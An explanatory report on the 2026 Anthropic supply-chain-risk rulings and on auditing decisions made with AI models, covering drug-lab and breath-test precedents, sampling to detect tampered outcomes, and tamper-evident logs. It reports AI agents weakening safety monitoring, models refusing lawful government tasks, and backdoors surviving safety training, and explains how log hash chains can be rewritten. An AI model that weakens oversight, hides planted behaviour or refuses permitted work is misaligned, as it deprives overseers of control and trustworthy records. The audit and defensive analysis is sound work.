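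The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said the Department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, nor weapons that operate without human involvement. The Department objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military operations. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which lets the Department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use a law that could force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

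Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth made formal designations under two statutes on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Challenges under one of the statutes go straight to an appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

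### Three ways a vendor might interfere

Michael warned that the Department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Between them, his memo and the government's later arguments cover three kinds of interference, which call for different evidence:

- Anthropic could disable or alter the copy of Claude that the Department was already running.
- It could supply a new version with a hidden flaw.
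- It could openly restrict lawful uses, through its contract or through refusals trained into the model.

Anthropic had a strong answer to whether it could alter the running copy. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, said in a court declaration that once the company hands the model over to the Department or a contractor, it cannot change the model, switch it off or read what users type. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Miller and Swift (2026) reported in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* that the company also told the appeals court it had no "kill switch".

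The government offered no evidence against this. On 17 March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government eventually told Lin that live access was not its "true concern".

Few other customers could rely on the same answer. Anthropic could not reach the systems that ran Claude Gov, but the grants agency's vendor uses a model that runs on the provider's own servers.

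New versions are harder to defend, because Anthropic trains them. Ramasamy said that the Department and outside cloud companies test each one before the Department approves it. The testers use prompts that resemble real work, and compare the answers with the model's usual performance and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The government replied that the company could still "poison" a future model. Lawfare, a legal news site, reported that the government also feared undisclosed guardrails reflecting Anthropic's private view of morality. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

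Nobody disputed that Anthropic openly restricted some uses. The two bans existed only in the contract, and the company could not enforce them technically. But it trains its models to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and to follow a written set of principles. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this.

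An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

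### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The 2010 federal statute in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a sensitive system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, and a company that openly insists on its contract terms is not acting covertly.

Once the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models, its only argument specific to Anthropic was that, after the company's public criticism, it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but held that distrust was not enough without some articulable reason to expect secret sabotage. The Department had audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes and did not claim to have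 found any.

Lin also found the designation "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a government decision without a proper reasoned basis. Much of the evidence was about timing and procedure:

- Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, and Michael wrote the justification the following Monday.
- The government's main reason changed during the lawsuit, from interference in the middle of an operation to poisoned updates.
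- The statute requires the Secretary to consider less drastic measures, and nothing in the record showed that he had.
- The Department's own rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it while negotiating the contract.
- The government went on discussing cooperation with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos.

On its claim that the Department had punished it for its speech, Anthropic first had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive. The burden then shifted to the government to show that it would have acted the same way without the criticism. The government argued that it had really acted because Anthropic refused the contract term. But it had also said that Anthropic might secretly alter the model regardless of the contract, so Lin concluded that accepting the term would not have protected the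 company.

Under Lin's ruling, the Department can stop buying Claude without proof of tampering, but it needs evidence to designate a company a potential saboteur and shut it out of other companies' military work. The government said ordinary purchasing rules could not handle Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not raised this problem and that the ordinary rules appeared to cover it.

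The ruling is less convincing on whether tests could find a planted flaw. Lin relied on the Department's testing because the government submitted no evidence that the testing was inadequate. An expert witness could have cited the experiments in which hidden behaviour survived safety training or went undetected under questioning. This evidence would have strengthened the government's case against trusting any vendor's tests, but not its case for singling out Anthropic.

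Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) makes a different criticism in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer argues that Lin gave too little weight to the military's uncertainty when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over its lawful uses. That uncertainty exists even if the supplier is honest.

### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, took this concern more seriously. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the other designation, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 statute in this case is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use.

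The majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the passage in which the majority said that it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and more than once these had stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute about the overseas operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority thought this was ample support for the designation.

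The lack of a kill switch did not help Anthropic, because the company shapes each new version of the model through training. The Department could avoid that influence only by keeping its old version, and the majority wrote that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

A commander whose software refuses a lawful order has the same problem whether the developer meant to cause harm or prevent it. But every AI company trains its models and decides what they should refuse, so on this reading almost any of them could meet the definition. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a supply chain risk.

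The majority also deferred more to the Secretary. In April, the court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Department gets AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao questioned at the May hearing whether the court could second-guess Hegseth. In September, they allowed him to make a "clean break" without first studying every use of Claude by every contractor.

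The courts also disagreed about whether advance notice would have made a difference. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the Department's "core misunderstanding" of its technology if notified before the designation. The Washington majority called any lack of notice harmless, because Anthropic had since made its case to Hegseth, who rejected it on 3 June.

In dissent, Henderson read "manipulate" as limited to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because the statute lists it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In Henderson's view, it should not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise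 argues that the majority relied too much on a dictionary and too little on what Congress said about the threats it had in mind.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The former CIA director Leon Panetta was among the request's supporters, Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the designation under the 2018 statute stands. In California, both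 sides agreed to pause the government's appeal against a temporary order that Lin made in March until the Washington court ruled.

### Where the rulings differ

The two rulings do not formally contradict each other. The government told the D.C. Circuit that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The majority agreed and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

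| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does an open restriction count? | No, the statute is about covert acts | Yes, if it stops the product from doing what users need |
| Main evidence | A thin record, and Anthropic's undisputed account of its access | Restrictions trained into Claude, past refusals and the dispute over the operation |
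| Deference to the Secretary | Some, but he needs an articulable reason to expect sabotage | Enough to let him decide how much risk to accept |
| Why the Department acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In California, the uncertainty counted against the Department because it had no evidence that Anthropic would secretly alter a model. In Washington, it counted against Anthropic, and better proof about access would probably not have changed the result, because the majority objected to the training itself, which no developer can give up.

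Neither ruling establishes how much a public body must prove to someone it has turned down. The grants agency could decline to renew its vendor's contract over a suspicion, but that would not entitle it to tell an applicant that the model had worked properly.

### Facts that would have narrowed the dispute

Much of the argument was about technical facts that the Department could have established before it acted:

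1. **Whether Anthropic had any connection to the installed model**, including through the cloud companies. The Department's engineers could have checked this, and might have spared it the claim about interference during operations.
2. **Whether the installed file was the one the Department had tested.** Comparing hashes would have answered this, and attestation could have shown which file was running.
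3. **How often Claude Gov refused lawful military tasks.** If it refused 6 tasks out of 3,000 and a rival model refused 5, the Department would have had little reason to single out Anthropic. If it refused 300, the majority's concern would have been much easier to justify.
4. **How many planted flaws the Department's tests could find.** Its testers could have planted flaws in copies of a downloadable model and asked colleagues to look for them.
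5. **How long an old version would stay useful.** If the Department could manage with one for a year, it would have time to test each new version thoroughly and reject any it distrusted.

These facts would have separated the accusation of sabotage from the question of whether a supplier should have any say over how the military uses its product. The two require different evidence, and these facts would not have settled the second.

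Nobody asked either court whether the Department's past work with Claude was sound. The Department had used the model in connection with military operations since 2024, according to the April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In March it gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude. Six more months of use would have been reckless if Anthropic could alter the running copy, but reasonable if only future versions posed a danger. Either way, a flaw in the versions already installed could have affected two years of work. The Department audited the software for malicious or unintended intrusions, but such an audit does not test whether Claude's answers were right.

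## What should happen to past decisions once the model is in doubt?

The Department of War could look for another supplier, but it still would not know whether its two years of past work with Claude was sound. Any institution that comes to doubt a model faces the same problem with decisions it has already made. Suppose that 2,000 of the grants agency's 12,000 applicants won a grant. The agency has five broad choices, and the four views support different ones.

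| Choice | What the agency would do | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Let the decisions stand | Nothing, unless someone shows a fault | People who presume that a system is sound |
| Reopen on request | Offer a new decision to anyone who asks | People who presume soundness, once there is some sign of a fault, and people who want proof of integrity in proportion to the stakes |
| Re-decide a sample | Have people decide some applications again, and go further if the results are bad | People who put testing first |
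| Re-decide all | Have people decide again every application that turned on the score | People who want reasons independent of the model |
| Annul all | Treat every such decision as void at once, then start again | People who want strict proof of integrity |

The last two choices differ in what happens while a decision is reconsidered. Annulling a conviction frees the person from it immediately, and annulling the loss of a benefit restarts the payments. But annulling a grant rejection leaves the applicant with neither a grant nor a decision, and annulling an award could stop the work of a winner who did nothing wrong. The agency would do better to leave the awards in place while it reconsiders the rejections, and to set aside money for any rejections it reverses.

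### When the outcome would have been the same

An institution that admits a flaw may still be able to keep a decision if the flaw did not affect the outcome. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", which means overlooking harmless mistakes. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), a veterans' benefits case, the Supreme Court held that the person challenging a decision must normally show that the error caused harm. A rejected applicant who could show only that the wrong version of the model ran might therefore lose.

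The rule has limits, because courts are reluctant to guess how an agency would have used its discretion. In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), an appeals court found legal errors in a regulator's decision to ban a bank executive from the industry, but upheld the ban anyway. The Supreme Court ordered the appeals court to send the case back to the regulator, which could have chosen a lighter penalty. The result might have been different if the law had left the regulator no choice. By that reasoning, a court could uphold the rejection of an application that exceeded the funding limit, but should be slower to uphold the rejection of one that fell two points short on merit.

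In England, section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 excuses an error if the outcome was "highly likely" to have been much the same without it (Green and Rowlands, *Making a difference*, 2026). A court may disregard this rule for reasons of exceptional public interest.

A recent case shows that a public body cannot just assert that the outcome would have been the same. In *R (Hippolyte) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a judge found that the Home Secretary had wrongly restricted her own discretion in an immigration case. He still relied on section 31(2A) to refuse a remedy, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different* (2026). The Court of Appeal overturned that refusal in 2025, the first such reversal on appeal, as Jackson notes in *The "highly likely" test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*. The judgment confirms that the public body normally needs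 evidence, such as a witness statement, and that courts excuse some errors less readily than others, according to Administrative Court Blog's *First appellate reversal of "no substantial difference" finding* (2025). If the grants agency's staff rejected everything below the cut-off without looking further, an applicant might complain that the staff had also failed to use their discretion.

Both countries' tests compare the decision with what would have happened without the flaw, so the comparison depends on what the flaw was. If the vendor ran an unapproved version, the comparison is with the score the approved version would have given, which nobody can obtain once the provider has retired that version. If the flaw was relying on an unverifiable score at all, the comparison is with a decision made by people, which the agency can still get by having people reread the application.

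### The Massachusetts drug laboratories

These tests were designed for one case at a time, but Massachusetts courts have had to deal with tens of thousands of cases in which technical evidence was in doubt.

The chemist Annie Dookhan began testing suspected drugs at a state laboratory in Boston in 2003. In August 2012 she confessed to grouping samples that looked alike, testing a few and reporting results for all of them. She had also contaminated some negative samples to make them positive, and faked reports meant to show that a testing machine was working. She had handled samples in more than 40,000 cases and might not be able to say which samples she had tested properly, as the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court recounts in *Bridgeman vs. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017).

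No defendant could prove that Dookhan had mishandled a particular sample. In 2014 the court therefore presumed misconduct in every case where a defendant pleaded guilty after Dookhan had signed the certificate. Defendants still had to show a reasonable probability that they would have gone to trial if they had known about the misconduct. The court thought this fair because people can give evidence about why they pleaded guilty. A rejected grant applicant doesn't know how the agency used the score, so an agency that followed the Massachusetts approach should have to show that the score made no difference.

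Few defendants came forward. In September 2016 the prosecutors' contractor sent about 21,000 letters. By late October, defendants had filed 20 motions and prosecutors had filed 175, together covering less than 1% of the cases. Prosecutors thought many people saw no reason to reopen the past, but the court blamed the letters. They came from a claims company, in envelopes that could be mistaken for junk mail, and did not mention the right to a lawyer. The Spanish translation of "vacated" meant moving out of a building. More than 5,700 letters came back undelivered.

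In January 2017 the court refused to dismiss all the cases at once, partly because that would have presumed that the misconduct had affected every outcome. It gave prosecutors 90 days to either drop each case for good or certify that they could prove what the drug was without Dookhan's work, for example by retesting the sample. In April the court dismissed 21,587 cases, according to its announcement, *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach* (2017). Prosecutors could still retry a few hundred others, the Boston radio station WBUR (2017) reported. Most of the convictions were apparently for possession alone and nearly everyone had finished their sentence, so prosecutors had little to lose by dropping them.

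Sonja Farak, a chemist at a second state laboratory, in Amherst, began taking methamphetamine from the laboratory's reference supply in late 2004 or early 2005. By 2009 she was also stealing from samples the police sent in, and she later replaced some of what she took with soap or candle wax. She changed the weights on drug receipts, manipulated the computer inventory to assign herself the samples she wanted, and tampered with other chemists' samples. After her arrest in January 2013, the state Attorney General's office assumed that the misconduct had lasted six months. Two of its lawyers then withheld Farak's mental health records and misled a judge.

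In *Committee for Public Counsel Services v. Attorney General* (2018), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ordered the dismissal of all the affected cases, citing the lawyers' misconduct as well as Farak's. It worked out which cases those were from the evidence of when each kind of tampering began:

- Prosecutors had already agreed to drop the cases in which Farak signed the certificate.
- The court added every methamphetamine case from Farak's time at the laboratory, because she had been using up the reference supply and eventually watered it down.
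- It also added every drug case tested from January 2009 until the laboratory closed in January 2013, whichever chemist had signed.

The final total was more than 24,000 convictions in 16,449 cases, according to WBUR's *More Than 24,000 Tainted Drug Convictions Tossed In Mass* (2019).

The grants agency could narrow its review in the same way. If the vendor's records showed one change of model, in May, the agency could start with the applications scored after it. But it should be wary of an early estimate of the period affected. In Amherst that estimate grew from six months to about eight years, and Farak had altered some of the records that investigators might have used to check it.

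### The Massachusetts breath tests

The breath test cases are closer to the grants agency's problem, because the device could work well but the records of how officials had checked it were poor. From 2011, Massachusetts police tested drivers with the Alcotest 9510. The state's Office of Alcohol Testing had to certify each machine every year. Until September 2014, the office had no written procedure for doing so, and its scientists passed the method on by word of mouth.

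In February 2017 a judge ruled that the machine could produce reliable results, but presumed that tests on machines certified before the written procedure were unreliable. Prosecutors could still try to show that the office had calibrated a particular machine properly.

That August it came out that the office had been hiding failures. It had given the court 1,976 certification worksheets, only 11 of which recorded a failure, and withheld 432 others that did, according to *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (Gaziano, 2023). Including the withheld worksheets raises the share of failures from 0.6% to 18%. The judge eventually excluded all results from June 2011 to 18 April 2019, and the state notified about 27,000 people. Silvia, who had been one of the state's lead lawyers in the litigation, thought the problems had probably begun even earlier (*Breath Test Litigation Update*, 2023).

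In April 2023 the state's highest court applied the rule from the Dookhan cases. It presumed misconduct, but drivers still had to show that they would probably not have pleaded guilty if they had known about it. Lindsey Hallinan's test had shown nearly three times the legal limit. The court let her withdraw her admission because the other evidence was fairly thin and her lawyer would have advised going to trial if there had been no test result.

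The court would not dismiss every case. Prosecutors can prove drunk driving in other ways, such as with police officers' observations, whereas a drug case depends on proof of the drug. In 2025 the Massachusetts Appeals Court refused relief in *Commonwealth vs. D.H.*, where the other evidence was strong.

| | Dookhan | Farak | Breath tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | A chemist reported tests she had not done | A chemist stole and replaced samples | The office had no written procedure and hid failures |
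| Scale | 21,587 cases dismissed | 16,449 cases dismissed | About 27,000 people notified |
| Who had to act | Prosecutors, after few defendants came forward | Prosecutors, then the court | Each driver |
| Time taken | 4 years 8 months from confession to mass dismissal | 5 years 9 months from arrest to the court's order | 5 years 8 months from discovery of the hidden worksheets to the ruling, with individual cases continuing |
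| Remedy | Charges dropped for good | Charges dropped for good | Test result excluded, and a chance to withdraw the plea |

In the Dookhan cases, the outcome depended heavily on who had to act first. Writing to defendants led to fewer than 200 motions in about seven weeks, while requiring prosecutors to justify each conviction led to the dismissal of more than 21,000 cases in three months. If the grants agency wrote to its 10,000 rejected applicants and got the same response rate as the letters to defendants, it would reopen fewer than 100 decisions. More applicants would probably reply, because they applied recently and still want the money, but those without a lawyer or good English might again be the least likely to do so.

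The agency could instead borrow the 90-day rule. It would certify the rejections that the application alone justifies, such as those for exceeding the funding limit, and reconsider the rest. But prosecutors could drop a conviction with little effort, while the agency cannot give everyone a grant. It has good reason to find out how many of the old decisions were wrong before committing to thousands of new ones.

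### What a random sample can show

Courts have used samples before to handle large numbers of claims. In *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos* (1996), which the Massachusetts court cited, a US appeals court approved damages for nearly 10,000 victims of the Marcos regime in the Philippines, based partly on a random sample of 137 claims. Sampling works for compensation because a court can spread the money across a group. An agency cannot use a sample to decide which applicant should get a grant, but it can use one to decide how much further to extend its review.

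Suppose the agency picks 300 of its 12,000 applications at random, people decide them again without the model, and no outcome changes. If the new decisions are right, the calculation goes like this:

1. Let *p* be the share of all 12,000 outcomes that are wrong. A randomly chosen outcome is right with probability 1 − *p*.
2. The chance that all 300 are right is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.
3. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05.
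4. Solving this gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), which is about 0.01, or 1%.
5. One per cent of 12,000 is 120.

The agency could therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 120 outcomes were wrong. It could not say which ones, so it should still offer a new decision to any rejected applicant who asks.

In practice some outcomes will change, if only because people disagree about merit. If 9 of the 300 changed, the best estimate would be 3%, or 360 applications, and the upper bound would be about 5%, or roughly 600. The agency could have a second group of people decide the same 300 to check whether the changes were due to a fault in the model. If the two groups disagreed on about nine, the changes would not be evidence that the model had done worse than people.

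A bound of 120 is reassuring about a fault that strikes at random, but an attacker might need to change far fewer outcomes than that. Suppose someone tampered with the scores of 60 particular applications. Each has a 300 in 12,000 chance of being in the sample, or 2.5%. The chance that the sample misses all 60 is about

(1 − 0.025)⁶⁰ = 0.22, or 22%.

To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the agency needs a sample of size *n* for which (1 − *n*/12,000)⁶⁰ = 0.05. This gives *n* = 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/60)), or about 584.

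### Looking where an attacker would

The agency is much more likely to find affected applications if it guesses what an attacker wanted. If someone tampered with the model to win money, the affected applications would be among those that became awards. If all 60 were among the 2,000 awards and the agency drew its sample of 300 from those awards, each would have a 15% chance of being included. The chance of missing all 60 would be about 0.85⁶⁰, or one in 17,000.

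If the attacker had instead marked down 60 rivals, a sample of awards would include none of them. The agency therefore needs both a random sample of the whole round and a targeted one. The targeted sample could cover:

- the largest awards
- applications just above and just below the cut-off, where a small nudge is enough to change the outcome
- applicants with ties to the vendor, the provider or the agency's own staff, and their closest competitors
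- proposals on subjects that a government or company might want to suppress.

Someone outside the agency and the vendor should draw up the list, because an insider with something to hide would know which cases to leave off. The agency also has to report the two samples separately. If 10 of 300 targeted outcomes changed, that would not mean 3% of the whole round was wrong.

Reviewers may not recognise an altered application even when it is in their sample, because a single changed outcome looks like an ordinary disagreement. A pattern across applications is more informative. If new reviewers reversed 12 of 100 awards to applicants with ties to the vendor but only 3 of 100 other awards, the agency should review every award to an applicant with such ties. It should decide before it starts what result would make it review more cases, as in a risk-limiting audit of an election.

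### Reviewers who have not seen the score

All these figures depend on the new reviewers noticing wrong decisions. Reviewers who can see the model's score may miss some, since people readily followed biased advice in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Suppose that seeing the score led reviewers to confirm half of the wrong decisions they would otherwise have reversed. If they then changed none of 300 decisions, the upper bound would be about 2%, or 240 applications, instead of 120. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 60 altered applications, the agency would need to re-decide about 1,140 instead of 584.

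Besides hiding the model's score, the agency should include successful applications among those it sends to reviewers. If it sent only rejected ones, reviewers would know the original result. It should also exclude staff who handled the applications the first time and remove any summary or comments the model wrote. Reviewers should apply the original criteria and cut-off, because otherwise a changed outcome might only reflect a change in the rules.

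This would be practical for a sample. If the agency chose 300 applications at random and targeted another 300, and two people each spent an hour on every application, four reviewers could finish in about two months.

The reviewers also need the original material. Massachusetts prosecutors could retest drugs only if they still existed and nobody had replaced them. Farak had swapped some for fakes. The grants agency still has its applications, and it could compare them with copies from the applicants in the sample. A hospital that has deleted the recording of a consultation and kept only an AI transcript has nothing to give a blind reviewer. If it doubts the transcript, it will have to see the patient again.

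## What audit evidence would be enough?

If the hospital had kept the recording, it could have checked the transcript without seeing the patient again. Records like this are usually easy to keep at the time and impossible to recreate later, so an institution has to choose which ones to keep before it makes its first decision. An evidence file is the set of records an institution keeps so that others can check a decision it made with a model.

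A good evidence file can show which version of the model ran, whether it was the approved one, whether its output affected the decision, and how thoroughly anyone looked for tampering. No evidence file can prove that nobody tampered with the model before the institution approved it.

### What goes into the file

| Item | Question it answers | Who creates it | Who can check it | What it leaves unproved |
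|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved snapshot and its hash | Which model did the institution approve? | The institution, with a hash from the developer | Anyone with the weights; for a closed model, the provider or an auditor it admits | That the approved model was clean |
| Configuration | Which instructions, filters, tools and settings applied? | The vendor and provider, each for its own part | The institution, as far as they disclose it | That there were no hidden filters |
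| Input | What did the model read? | A logging program at the institution | The applicant, who has the original | That nobody added text further along |
| Output | What did the model answer? | The same program | An appeal panel | That the answer was right |
| Time | Which version and known faults does this decision fall under? | The same program, with a receipt from outside | Anyone with the receipt | The exact minute |
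| Change history | What changed after approval? | The provider, vendor and institution | A regulator who compares their records | That nobody made an unannounced change |
| Test results for that snapshot | How well did this version work? | An independent tester | Anyone with the test method and data | That this decision was right |
| Who could make changes | Who had the opportunity to tamper? | Each organisation, for its own staff | A security auditor | That nobody stole a password |
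| What the human decided and why | Did the output affect the decision? | The official, before seeing the output | The applicant and an appeal panel | That the written reason was the real one |

These items are much less useful if they don't refer to each other. A test report that names the vendor's product but not the version cannot support any particular score. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small open-source logging program that builds in these references. It records six kinds of event: a source document, a search for material, a change to data, a model's output, a decision and a person's sign-off. Each entry lists the earlier entries it depends on, so a reviewer can start from a rejection and work back through the score to the application.

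The input has to include the vendor's instructions as well as the application. If the model is closed, the institution can record the provider's model ID and ask the provider for a signed statement of the model's hash. It can also ask the provider to keep the snapshot for an auditor until the last appeal is over, even if ordinary customers lose access sooner.

### Three levels

Keeping all nine items for every use of a model would be excessive, since a minor use such as correcting punctuation doesn't need a chain of evidence. Three levels of evidence would probably cover most cases.

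| Level | Typical use | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Correcting letters, searching for documents | The product's name, the dates of use, and a final text that a person has approved |
| Standard | Giving staff a score or summary of an application they also read in full | The version identifier, configuration, complete input and output, time, and the official's reasons, written first |
| Full | Rejecting people below a cut-off, stopping a benefit, refusing a loan, dismissing an employee | All nine items, a log that nobody involved can rewrite, and new tests after each change |

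A use of AI can move up a level without any change to the software. Officials who read every application in full in January may only glance at them by June. An institution can watch for this by counting how often officials disagree with the score. If they agreed with the score in all of the last 1,000 cases, the institution should treat the score as the decision and keep the full file.

The grants agency rejected people below a cut-off, so it needed the full level. This is what the file for one rejected application might have looked like:

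| Item | Entry for application 4,310 |
|---|---|
| Approved snapshot | The provider's dated model ID, which the agency approved on 2 February. The agency's auditor has the hash |
| Configuration | Version 7 of the vendor's instructions, with its hash, and version 3 of the scoring rubric. The provider does not disclose its filters |
| Input | The applicant's 31-page file, and the complete text that went to the model |
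| Output | 58 out of 100, against a cut-off of 60, with the model's comments. One run |
| Time | 14 May, 10:42. The audit office's receipt for that day's log |
| Change history | The vendor replaced version 6 of its instructions on 20 April. The provider announced no changes |
| Test results | In a blind reading of 400 applications, readers disagreed with version 7 about 21 outcomes and with each other about 19 |
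| Who could make changes | Two named engineers at the vendor, for the instructions. An unknown number of the provider's staff, for the weights and filters |
| Human decision | Rejected. The officer's note from 9:15 that morning says that the budget on page 12 leaves out staff costs |

If the provider later announced that its service had been faulty between 10:00 and 11:00 that day, the agency could list every application from that hour and score them again. Without the times, it might have to rescore the whole round.

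The agency admits gaps in two entries, because it doesn't know what filters the provider uses or how many of the provider's staff could have changed the model. These gaps hardly matter for this application, because the applicant can see on page 12 that the staff costs are missing, whatever the model did. The gaps would matter a great deal if the officer had written nothing before seeing the score.

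### Who can check what

An official or appeal panel can read the application alongside the model's comments, compare the logged version with the approved one, and look for a fault notice covering that date. Software can check the version automatically and hide scores from unapproved versions. But the official has to trust the vendor's and provider's statements.

A regulator with legal powers can demand the vendor's and provider's logs and compare them with the institution's, read the instructions the vendor keeps secret, and have someone test the live service. If it supervises several institutions that use the same vendor, it can also notice a fault that they had each attributed to chance.

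The applicant is best placed to check whether the model received the whole application. They can also check whether the stated reason is true and whether the version identifier matches the one the agency published. But each applicant sees only one case, just as each Post Office branch operator saw only one branch, so they cannot tell whether the model marks down a whole group. The agency should therefore publish its test results and change history for the whole round. Applicants who agreed to pool their files could then look for patterns themselves.

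### What an institution can say when something is missing

Most real files will have holes, and an institution can still be honest about them.

| Missing item | It may say | It may not say |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | "We used this vendor's product between these dates" | "The approved model scored your application" |
| The provider's filters | "This snapshot ran, but we do not know which filters applied" | "Nothing about the system had changed" |
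| Complete input | "This is the score we received" | "The model read your whole application" |
| Tests of that snapshot | "We tested an earlier version" | "Tests show that this model is accurate" |
| List of who could make changes | "We know of no unauthorised change" | "Nobody could have altered the model" |
| Reasons written before the score | "An officer reviewed the application after seeing the score" | "An officer independently reached the same view" |

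"We know of no unauthorised change" is true of an institution that never looked. It should add what it did to look, and when.

### Who should hold the log

Nobody with an interest in the decision should control the log. Fujitsu and the Massachusetts breath test office each controlled the records of their own failures, and a better log would not have helped much if they had still controlled it.

Nakrani's program links its entries in a chain by including each entry's hash in the next, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. In 2,000 trials in which Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries, the program detected every change. But Nakrani acknowledges that whoever controls the storage can change an entry and recompute the rest of the chain. Suppose the agency's log has one entry per application and somebody lowers the score in entry 4,310. They must recompute 7,691 hashes,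 from that entry onward, which takes less than a fifth of a second at Nakrani's measured speed of about 22 millionths of a second per entry.

The remedy, as with a transparency log, is to give the latest hash to someone outside:

1. A logging program sits between the agency and the vendor's service and records each request and answer.
2. The vendor's service and the agency's staff have no permission to change or delete entries.
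3. Every night the program sends its latest hash to an outside body, such as the national audit office.
4. The outside body stores the hash with the date and returns a signed receipt.
5. The agency sends the applicant the receipt with the decision.

If anyone rewrites the log afterwards, its hashes will no longer match the receipts. The audit office would receive about 240 lines of 64 characters over the eight months and would never see an application. The arrangement would miss entries that were false from the start, entries changed before the nightly hash, and requests that bypassed the logging program. Comparing the number of entries with the vendor's bill would help detect those requests.

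The AI system must not control the log either. A model's own account of what it did is just more output. A model that works as an agent, using office software by itself, may also have permission to edit files. In October 2026 OpenAI described cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported. Even an agent with no bad intentions might delete a log because someone asked it to free disk space.

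### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on record-keeping. They apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that sort job applicants, assess people's credit or decide who gets essential public benefits.

- **Article 11 and Annex IV** require the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. It must identify the version and how it relates to earlier ones, describe later changes, and include dated and signed test reports.
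- **Article 12** requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life.
- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.
- **Article 26** sets the same minimum for the logs that the institution controls. It also requires competent human oversight, and the institution must tell people when it uses such a system to make or assist decisions about them.

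None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of them. Amendments in 2026 moved it to 2 December 2027 for uses like hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

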